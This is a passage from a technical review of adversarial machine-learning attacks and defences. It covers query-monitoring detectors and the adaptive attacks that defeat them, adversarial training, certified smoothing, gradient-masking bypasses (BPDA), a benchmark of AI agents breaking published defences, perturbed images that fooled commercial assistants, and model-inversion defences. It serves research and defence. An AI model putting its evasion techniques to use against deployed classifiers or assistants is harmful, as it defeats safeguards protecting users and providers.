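In query-based evasion, the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to detect an attack in progress. Their system compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if they are too similar to it. An attacker can get around the ban by opening more accounts.

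*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed that gap by comparing queries from all accounts and rejecting suspicious ones instead of banning users. It rounds the pixel values, converts many overlapping runs of pixels into short codes, and keeps a small set of these codes as the image's fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their codes, so Blacklight can find a match quickly among millions of stored queries.

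In the Blacklight paper's tests, the defence detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. It caught over 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, and rejecting the detected queries cut the success rate to 0%. Against the 2019 system, attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. A provider has to clear the stored fingerprints occasionally, perhaps once a day, but an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years for even the fastest successful attack.

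Blacklight also withstood early attempts to disguise queries by rotating, shifting or adding noise to the images. Large changes to the images avoided detection but made the attacker's measurements unreliable.

Better adaptive attacks overturned those results. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four detection systems, including Blacklight, against adapted versions of six standard evasion attacks. The best of these raised the success rate against each system from near 0% to almost 100%, on several data sets and with a practical number of queries. The attacker didn't need to know which system was in use, because each rejection reveals something about what the system treats as similar. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the defences, but the success rate stayed high.

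Stricter detection can catch more attacks but also flag more honest users. The provider must choose a threshold above which two queries count as too similar, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses the resulting trade-off. An honest customer who submits stills from a security camera, for example, may be flagged for sending long runs of nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) raises this objection to both the 2019 system and Blacklight, and reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

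The 2026 study also discusses boundary detection, which looks for a series of queries for which the model's two highest scores are almost equal. This avoids comparing images, but an attacker sending such queries is probably already close to a successful adversarial example.

The published tests of these systems cover evasion, and the systems probably give less protection against inversion. Blacklight depends on the attacker's queries resembling one original image, which an inversion attacker doesn't have. SMILE's first 2,500 queries are unrelated random faces, and BREP-MI's samples are spread across the generator's range, so their pixels may have little in common. Boundary detection is suited to catching attackers who follow the boundary, but BREP-MI is designed to move away from it.

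Li, Zhang and colleagues expect providers to notice large numbers of similar faces in the later stages of an inversion attack. A system that compared facial features instead of pixels might detect them, but it would have to allow customers to submit many photos of the same person, which is a normal use of face recognition.

### Attacks that bypass the interface

An evasion attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model may send the target only one query, the finished example. The defender then has no series of similar images to detect, and rounding or hiding the scores doesn't help because the attacker doesn't use them. Li, Shan and colleagues left attacks from substitute models outside Blacklight's scope and recommended combining Blacklight with adversarial training.

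Surrogates also make query restrictions less effective against inversion. Once SMILE's attacker has collected the first 2,500 answers, they do most of the remaining work on their own computer, and a provider who tightens the limits later can't take those answers back.

None of these measures affects an attacker who has the target model's parameters, because that attacker does not need the interface. If the developer has published the parameters or supplied them to customers, any protection has to be in the model itself.

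## Defences against evasion

Defences that do not rely on the query interface change the model or how its inputs are processed. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on such defences, but later attacks broke many of the defences proposed. Adversarial training has held up best under testing, and randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Adversarial training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robust training methods, write adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) as a min-max problem:

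min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the evasion attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. Attack the current model, usually with several steps of PGD, to find a perturbation of each example that raises the loss as much as possible within the budget.
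3. Compute the loss on the altered examples, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Each update changes the model, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

Take the two-feature model from the first section, with score s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, and a training example (1, 1) labelled "no match". With a budget of 0.34 per feature, the worst perturbation raises both features to 1.34. The score there is 0.02, so the model wrongly outputs "match". The slope of the loss is 0.505 × 1.34, or about 0.68, for each weight, and 0.505 for the constant. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives

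s = 1.93x₁ + 0.93x₂ − 4.05

The model now classifies the altered example correctly, with a score of about −0.2, and an attacker has to raise both features by 0.41 instead of 0.33. But it misses a genuine match at (1.5, 1.1), whose score has fallen from 0.1 to −0.13. Training on the real matches would push the boundary back. However, if a match and a non-match differ by less than twice the budget in every feature, no boundary can classify both correctly under every change within the budget.

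TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, has an adjustable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered example plus a penalty for any difference between the model's answers to the unaltered and altered versions. A larger penalty makes the model more robust but usually less accurate.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and researchers who choose their own attack tend to flatter their own defence. The four attacks in AutoAttack need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

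- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same search with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so that multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation did, changes nothing
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack
- the Square Attack, which needs no gradients

Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, used it to retest more than 50 defended models in 2020. Robust accuracy was lower than in earlier tests for all but one model, often by more than ten percentage points, according to a review by Talluri (2026) in *Auto-ART*. Even a long run of projected gradient descent (PGD) can overestimate robustness. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 study of ImageNet models, 100 steps of PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did for eleven networks.

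RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, an undefended CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% accuracy, and the best entry had 65.9%. Four published defences scored between 0% and 1.35%.

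*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best entry had reached 75.28% by July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust entry in each category. The last column shows how much clean accuracy all the defended models in that category lose on average, compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design.

| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
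|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

An attacker who has the best model's parameters can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, both on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and on ImageNet.

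All four leaders use MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the internal values of an already robust network. Removing them also sets their gradients to zero, so AutoAttack may be less reliable on these entries than on a network that has only had adversarial training.

### What adversarial training costs

The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, while the best undefended model misclassifies 0.5%. That comparison is unfair to the robust model because the two have different designs. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, but for about half the models Bunzel had to use the published accuracy of a related design. With exact matches only, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points across the four categories. The loss has shrunk over time, partly because of extra training data, which about a quarter of the defended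 CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ category used.

Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD also takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary parameter update.

A network can also learn to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap between a network's performance under attack on training data and on new data. The limit rises with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps.

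The most serious weakness for a defender is that training protects poorly against kinds of perturbation it left out. For example, the MNIST network that had learned to resist L∞ attacks failed almost completely against the Square Attack under L2. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing. Training on several kinds of perturbation at once helps, but an attacker can still look for one that the developer did not think of.

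### What AutoAttack can miss

Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack cannot check how far its result is from the worst case. According to Talluri, a later attack, Margin Decomposition, found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

RobustBench's main rankings also leave out attacks that change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests such attacks on models that include nine RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10, allowing changes to 20 pixels on the robust models. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, its new attack succeeded on 455 images that a version of AutoAttack for such changes missed. The older attack succeeded on 263 that the new one missed, so neither attack alone gives a reliable measure of robustness.

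A fixed attack can also fail because of a defence's particular design. One recent design gives every real class a spare "dummy" class and converts any dummy prediction to the matching real class. An attack that pushes an image of a dog out of "dog" may only move it to "dummy dog", which the defence converts back to "dog". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) is an adaptive attack on this design.

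RobustBench addresses part of the problem by excluding some models, such as classifiers with zero gradients or randomised outputs. These restrictions make its figures more trustworthy for the models it lists, but they also mean that AutoAttack's good record there does not carry over to other kinds of defence.

### Randomized smoothing

An adversarially trained model may still be vulnerable to a better attack. Randomized smoothing can rule out successful attacks within a certain distance of the input. The provider makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

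Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

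The guarantee holds because moving the input by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of copies with any given label can change. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by d/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by d/σ, and the top label loses its lead when the two values are equal. In the example, a shift of 0.64 moves each term by 1.28, and both labels end up with a probability of 0.5. The argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so the guarantee also covers future attacks.

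In practice, the provider has to estimate p_A by counting votes. If a label wins 900 of 1,000 votes, a cautious estimate of p_A (with 99.9% confidence) is about 0.87, and the certified distance falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. More copies allow a larger certificate, but each copy is another run of the classifier. With σ = 0.5 and the same level of confidence, the largest distance that a unanimous vote can certify is:

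| Noisy copies per input | Largest certified L2 distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Stronger noise would raise these limits, but it also hides more of the image and makes the classifier less accurate.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the formula in 2019, reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by removing the noise with an image generator before classifying each copy.

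These distances are small. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photo, changes each stored value by a third of one level. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows L2 distances of up to about 6.1, over three times the largest certificate in the table, so certified accuracies are not comparable with RobustBench's figures.

A certificate also covers only changes within a stated distance of the original input. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that an attacker needs only one route that the defence leaves open. Rotating an image slightly, for instance, can produce a large L2 distance while barely changing how it looks.

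### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove, usually without adding noise, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer for a particular input. One method passes ranges through the model instead of single values. For the original two-feature model and the input (1, 1), a budget of 0.3 lets each feature range from 0.7 to 1.3. The score then lies between −1.9 and −0.1, so the answer is "no match" for every allowed change.

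In a deep network, the ranges become too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If a value a lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. An exact method can avoid this by considering each combination of active and inactive neurons separately, but 100 neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Fenaux and colleagues describe both verification and smoothing as often impractical because of the computation they require.

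The proof also depends on the software. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a test suite for verification programs, revealed bugs in three established ones.

### Why masking, cleaning and detection failed

Many defences that needed less computation worked by gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. If the two-feature model rounds each feature to the nearest 0.5 before computing the score, tiny changes to the input have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops at once. Yet raising both features of (1, 1) by just over 0.25 makes them round to 1.5, and the score becomes 0.5, a "match". Without the rounding, the attacker needed to raise them by 0.33, so the defence stops the standard attack but makes the model easier to fool.

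An adaptive attacker gets around the rounding with a technique called BPDA, which runs the real defence when computing the output but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounded values are close to the originals, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, recover the slopes 2 and 1, and raise both features. Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

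Both techniques also defeat most input cleaning, which tries to remove a perturbation before the model sees it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested cleaning on web-shop pages read by an AI agent. Against attackers who did not know the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Adaptive attacks cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test was small, but the drops are far larger than its margins of error.

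*DRIFT* (2025) similarly found that accuracy fell below 10% under adaptive attack for both JPEG compression and BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations. DRIFT's own defence, a set of filters, kept accuracy around 60% on one of the networks. That result comes from the defence's designers, and independent attackers have overturned many such results.

Diffusion purification cleans an input by adding noise and then using an image generator to remove it, in the hope that the perturbation is removed too. Early tests overstated its robustness because evaluators computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random draws. Work from 2025 cited in Talluri's review found that robustness collapsed once both errors were fixed, even in versions that took a majority vote. The review also reports that some training settings can cause gradient masking in TRADES,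 an adversarial training method.

Detectors have a different weakness. Instead of correcting the answer, a detector rejects inputs that look altered (query monitoring, by contrast, looks for a suspicious series of inputs). An attacker who knows the detector can treat it as a second model to fool. If D(x′) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the attacker minimizes

L(f(x′), t) + c · max(D(x′), 0)

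where t is the wanted wrong label and c sets the weight of the second term. The attacker must now meet two conditions, which usually takes a somewhat larger perturbation. Detectors that look convincing against ordinary adversarial examples have mostly learned what those examples look like, and the attacker is free to make different ones.

### The record of broken defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods in 2017. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

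That result made adaptive testing the expected standard, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, many of which their designers had already tested adaptively. The designers had often adjusted a standard attack without finding the part of the defence that was stopping it. In 2022, Croce and colleagues published an evaluation of nine defences that adapt while the model is in use.

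Carlini and Rando's benchmark tests whether AI agents can break defences against evasion. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images. The agent succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

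In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the original code broke 11 of the 51. Most of its failures came before the attack itself:

| Stage | Defences for which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 of 51 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 of 51 |
| Attack with one step (FGSM) | 13 of 51 |
| Attack with many steps (PGD) | 11 of 51 |

The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow. When a defence masked its gradients, the best agent never found the right remedy.

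Later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the final version that several agents together could break 37% of the defences in original code and 87% of the exercises. A single agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79%, respectively. Newer models would probably do better, since many of the early failures were programming problems. In the first version, an attempt on one defence cost about $0.50 to $4, so designers could afford to run such an agent on their own defence before publishing it. However, the agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

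By comparison, adversarial training looks solid. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had measured with twenty steps of PGD in 2017 by less than two percentage points. An attacker can use the model's exact gradients and still fail on the images counted as robust, so the defence does not depend on hiding anything. The certificates from randomized smoothing have a stronger basis because they rest on a proof, which a new attack cannot overturn if the proof is correct.

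### Whether small perturbations are the right target

A defence can pass all these tests and still protect a real system poorly, because attackers often don't need to keep a change invisible. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) recounts the objection that stickers or unusual inputs often work just as well. For example, a spam message can look odd and still serve the spammer if it gets through. Critics therefore see robustness to small perturbations as an academic puzzle whose solution lowers accuracy by several points.

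*PRBench* raises a different objection, that the worst case is too strict a standard for many uses. It measures probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations within the budget that leave the answer correct. If one in 10,000 random perturbations of an image causes an error, the model's probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.99%, while robust accuracy counts the image as a failure. Probabilistic robustness is more useful for estimating the effect of sensor noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who will search for the one perturbation that works. In tests on 229 models, adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for random perturbations did, though those methods kept clean accuracy higher.

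Small perturbations matter when a person sees the same image as the model and trusts the model's output, because a visible sticker would warn that person. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used ordinary PGD on public image models to alter pictures slightly, then gave them to commercial AI assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify people or accept prohibited images, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

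Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem. Progress on it has still been slow, even though a perturbation budget gives researchers an exact test of whether a defence has failed. Attacks on large language models, now the field's main focus, have no such agreed limit, so false claims of robustness are harder to expose.

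## Training defences against inversion

Protection against an attacker who has the model's parameters has to come from training. Researchers have tried two approaches. One aims to make the model retain less about its inputs, and the other aims to disrupt the attacker's search regardless of what the model retains. Most tests use the same demanding setting, in which the attacker has white-box access to a face classifier and a generator trained on tens of thousands of public face photos.

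Less accurate models tend to leak less, with or without a defence. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) measured this on FaceScrub by stopping the training of an undefended ResNet-152 early. Its test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.7%, and the attack accuracy of Plug-and-Play fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. A defence that lowers test accuracy by four points therefore has to lower attack accuracy by more than 25 points to be worth using.

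### Retaining less about the inputs

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, added a penalty to the training loss. Their defence, MID, minimizes

average of L(f(x), y) + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

Here I(X; Ŷ) is the mutual information between the input X and the model's output Ŷ, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the mutual information equals the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how varied they are. Four equally common outputs have an entropy of 2 bits. If training merges them into two equally common outputs, the entropy falls to 1 bit, and each output reveals less about the input that produced it.

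This penalty conflicts with accuracy. A model that tells 1,000 equally common people apart needs at least 1,000 different outputs, or about 10 bits, and can use fewer only by making mistakes. In *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) raised the weight of a similar penalty from 5 to 20, and a face model's test accuracy fell from about 85% to almost zero.

Calculating mutual information exactly for a deep network also takes too much computation. MID therefore adds randomness at an intermediate layer, whose output is Z, and penalizes an estimate of I(X; Z). The model computes its output from Z alone, so I(X; Ŷ) cannot be larger than I(X; Z). Wang and colleagues reported a better trade-off than with differential privacy, but acknowledged that MID does not prevent the attack.

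Peng and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by treating inputs and labels differently. Their defence, BiDO, minimizes

L(f(x), y) + λ₁ · Σ d(X, Zⱼ) − λ₂ · Σ d(Zⱼ, Y)

where Zⱼ is the output of intermediate layer j, Y is the correct label and d measures statistical dependence. The first sum penalizes layers for depending on the photo, and the second rewards them for depending on the label.

The version of BiDO that worked best uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures correlations between two quantities after transforming both. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Z = X². The covariance between X and Z is zero, although X completely determines Z. Squaring X first gives a covariance of 2/9, which reveals the dependence. HSIC combines the results of many such transformations into one number, which in theory is zero only when the two quantities are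 independent.

On a CelebA network, BiDO lowered the attack accuracy of KEDMI from 75.9% to 46.5%, but also lowered the network's test accuracy from 86.2% to 80.4%. MID did worse on both counts, with an attack accuracy of 69.6% and a test accuracy of 78.7%. Without the reward for depending on the label, the HSIC penalty left the network with a test accuracy of 0.8%.

BiDO looks weaker on FaceScrub. The BiDO model that Torp and colleagues trained had a test accuracy of 92.8% and an attack accuracy of 78.0%. Their early-stopped model was about one point less accurate, but its attack accuracy was 15 points lower, so BiDO may have given no more protection there than early stopping does.

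*Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) limits which parameters the private data can change and leaves the loss unchanged. Its method, TL-DMI, first trains the whole network on public data such as ImageNet, then freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photos. This adds little or no work, because developers often start from a publicly trained network anyway.

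The defence learns the early layers from public data. This choice was based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a result is to each parameter. Reconstruction depended most on the first few layers, while classification depended most on the last few. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in any collection of photos, so the network loses little by learning them this way.

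The number of frozen layers sets the balance between accuracy and leakage. In tests on CelebA by Torp and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-152 had a test accuracy of 83.8% and an attack accuracy of 49.7%. With five layers frozen, test accuracy fell to 81.4% and attack accuracy to 28.1%. With six frozen, they fell to 68.8% and 8.0%.

MIDRE (2025) restricts the training photos instead of the model's parameters. It erases random parts of the photos, so the model trains on fewer complete faces.

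### Disrupting the search

The best-known defence of the second kind changes the training labels. Normally the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. Label smoothing, a common way to make models generalize better, replaces this list y with

(1 − α) · y + α/C

where C is the number of labels. With three labels and α = 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that a negative α works as a defence. With α = −0.3, the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

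No confidence can reach the target of 1.2, so training never stops pushing the logits apart. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit is P − 1.2, where P is the confidence, and it is still −0.2 when P is 1. As a result, the model becomes extremely confident almost everywhere except close to the boundaries between classes.

Struppek and colleagues illustrated the effect on a toy problem with two features and three classes. The attacker started from an example of one class and searched for a point that the model assigned to another class with over 95% confidence. Against an ordinary model, the search took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training example. Against a model with negative smoothing, it took 53 steps and stopped just past the decision boundary, far from any training example. Against a model with positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended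 only 0.65 units from a training example.

The same pattern held for faces. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, an α of −0.05 lowered attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3% and test accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%. On CelebA, attack accuracy fell from 81.8% to 26.4%, and test accuracy again fell by about 3.5 points. Positive smoothing raised attack accuracy on CelebA to 92.9%, so a developer who uses positive smoothing only to improve test accuracy may be making the training data easier to reconstruct.

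*On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) proposes RoLSS, a defence that removes the skip connections in the network's last stage. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, giving F(x) + x instead of F(x). This also gives gradients a direct route back towards the input. If F has a slope of 0.1, the block's slope is 1.1 with the connection and 0.1 without it. A milder version, RoLSS-SSF, keeps the connections but usually multiplies the added input by 0.2, which gives a slope of 0.3 in this example.

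Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, so removing them can reduce accuracy. In later tests on CelebA, RoLSS reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 84.5% to 53.7%. The milder version was meant to restore some accuracy, but in these tests its accuracy was even lower, at 42.8%.

Trap-MID (2024) trains the network to output a person's name whenever an image contains a decoy, a trigger pattern that the developer invented for that person. An inversion attack searches for any image that produces the name, and the trigger produces it more easily than the face does. If the defence works, the attacker recovers the trigger instead of the face.

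### The same defences against adapted attacks

If a defence only disrupts the search, a different search may still succeed. Smith and colleagues tested nine inversion defences, one of them purely experimental, against the modified Plug-and-Play attack described earlier. The attack takes larger steps and uses either the usual loss or a negatively smoothed one, an idea borrowed from negative label smoothing.

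The table shows their results for ResNet-152. Each "adapted" figure is the highest attack accuracy among the standard attack and the two modified versions.

| Defence | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy, standard → adapted | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy, standard → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% → 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% → 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
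| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% → 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% → 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% → 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% → 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% → 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% → 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% → 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% → 30.2% |

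Smith and colleagues also attacked models trained with general-purpose methods such as adversarial training. Across all 13 kinds of model and both data sets, an adapted attack beat the standard one in 25 of 26 cases. The exception was on FaceScrub, against a model trained with the experimental method, which makes a model rely on non-robust features.

Attack accuracy against negative label smoothing, which had looked like the best defence on FaceScrub, rose from 10.5% to 46.7% with larger steps and the usual loss, and to 69.2% with larger steps and the smoothed loss. Attack accuracy against Trap-MID was 87.3%, higher than the standard attack achieves on an undefended model.

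Ho and colleagues showed that attack accuracy counts some faces as successes even though they look nothing like the right person, so part of the increase could be spurious. But the adapted attack also did better against the label-smoothing model on two other measures. A differently trained evaluator recognised 47.6% of its reconstructions, compared with 6.9% of the standard attack's. Smith and colleagues also used a general face-recognition network to measure the distance from each reconstruction to the person's closest training photo. The average fell from 1.22 to 0.80 with the adapted attack, about the same as for the standard attack on an undefended model (0.81).

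Some of the defences' designers had already tried adapting the attack. Struppek and colleagues varied the loss, the step size and the choice of starting faces, but did not combine the usual loss with larger steps. Trap-MID's designers tested attackers who knew that there were trapdoors, and attackers who knew the triggers. MIDRE's designers tested an attacker who knew which parts of the images were being erased. These tests focused on what the attacker knew about the defence, but the changes that worked in 2026 required almost no such knowledge.

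The adaptations were also crude. Smith and colleagues tried only one larger step size and suggest that others might work better. With IF-GMI, a different attack, the adaptations raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2%, but helped only slightly against the two skip-connection defences and not at all against the others. All these figures are minimum estimates of what an attacker could recover.

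### Which defences still help

On FaceScrub, every defence still reduced attack accuracy. The highest accuracy that any standard or adapted version of Plug-and-Play or IF-GMI reached against a ResNet-152 was 97.6% without a defence. It was 45.9% with TL-DMI, 49.2% with RoLSS-SSF, 59.0% with MID, 63.1% with RoLSS, 69.2% with negative label smoothing, 77.4% with MIDRE, 87.3% with Trap-MID and 93.5% with BiDO.

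The defences rank differently on different networks and datasets. MID did not reduce test accuracy on FaceScrub, but on CelebA it made the model less accurate and easier to invert than the undefended one. Negative label smoothing nearly halved the adapted attack's success rate on the CelebA ResNet-152, but on a second network design, DenseNet-169, it lowered the rate only from 67.4% to 61.1%.

TL-DMI has the most consistent results. Across both networks and both data sets, it lowered the adapted Plug-and-Play attack's success by 18 to 51 points and test accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Lower accuracy alone probably does not explain the drop in attack success. On FaceScrub, the adapted attack's success rate against TL-DMI was 45.9%, still well below the standard attack's 63.4% against the early-stopped model, though the TL-DMI model was 2.6 points less accurate.

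MIDRE also helped in all four combinations, by 26 to 47 points. It barely reduced test accuracy on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 but lowered it by 16 points on the CelebA DenseNet-169. The very low CelebA figures for RoLSS have little practical value, since few developers would deploy a face-recognition model that is wrong almost half the time.

A defence's settings can matter as much as its design. Struppek and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 92.0% for MID on a FaceScrub ResNet-152, barely below the accuracy against their undefended model. Torp and colleagues measured 39.1% for the same defence, network and data set, after training with a tenth of the usual learning rate. Smith and colleagues reused Torp and colleagues' model, so the table shows MID at close to its best.

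In the demanding setting described at the start, even the most successful defence left nearly half of the reconstructions recognisable to the evaluator. The two 2026 studies have the same three researchers and use many of the same trained models, so they are not independent.

### Whether retained information is the cause

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are all based on the theory that inversion succeeds because the model retains too much about its training photos. Torp and colleagues reject this theory and attribute the defences' success to a shift towards non-robust features. They ran three tests of the original theory.

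The first test measured HSIC between the training photos and the network's internal values at four successive points in a ResNet-152. In the undefended model, HSIC was between 71.7 and 72.7. With TL-DMI it was almost the same, although the standard attack's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 19.0%. With BiDO, which is designed to reduce HSIC, it rose to between 73.6 and 73.7. HSIC did fall at some points with other defences, from 72.7 to 62.0 at the last point with MID and from 72.7 to 29.7 at the third point with RoLSS.

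Torp and colleagues then changed BiDO's weights until HSIC did fall, to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3 at the first three points. Attack accuracy was 81.5%, slightly worse than with BiDO's normal settings.

At the fourth point, however, HSIC was still 71.8. The network computes the values at the fourth point entirely from those at the third, so the fourth cannot hold any information about a photo that the third lacks. Because HSIC rose from 9.3 to 71.8 between the two points, HSIC as these studies compute it does not track how much information a layer holds. The test discredits the measure that BiDO relies on, but the theory could still be right about information measured some other way.

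In the second test, the researchers shuffled the names on the training photos, so that a network could learn them only by memorizing individual images. The network got 99.6% of the shuffled training labels right and 0.1% of the test labels. Plug-and-Play failed against this network, producing reconstructions that were on average a distance of 1.25 from the closest training photo with the same label, compared with 0.77 for a normally trained network. Attack accuracy is not meaningful here because each label now covers photos of different people.

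This shows that memorizing photos is not enough to make class reconstruction work. But each label now covered a random mix of people, so there was no common face to reconstruct, and the attack would have failed no matter how much the network had memorized. An attack designed to recover individual photos might have done better. Torp and colleagues also note that TL-DMI's designers never said the information they wanted to limit had to be memorized photos.

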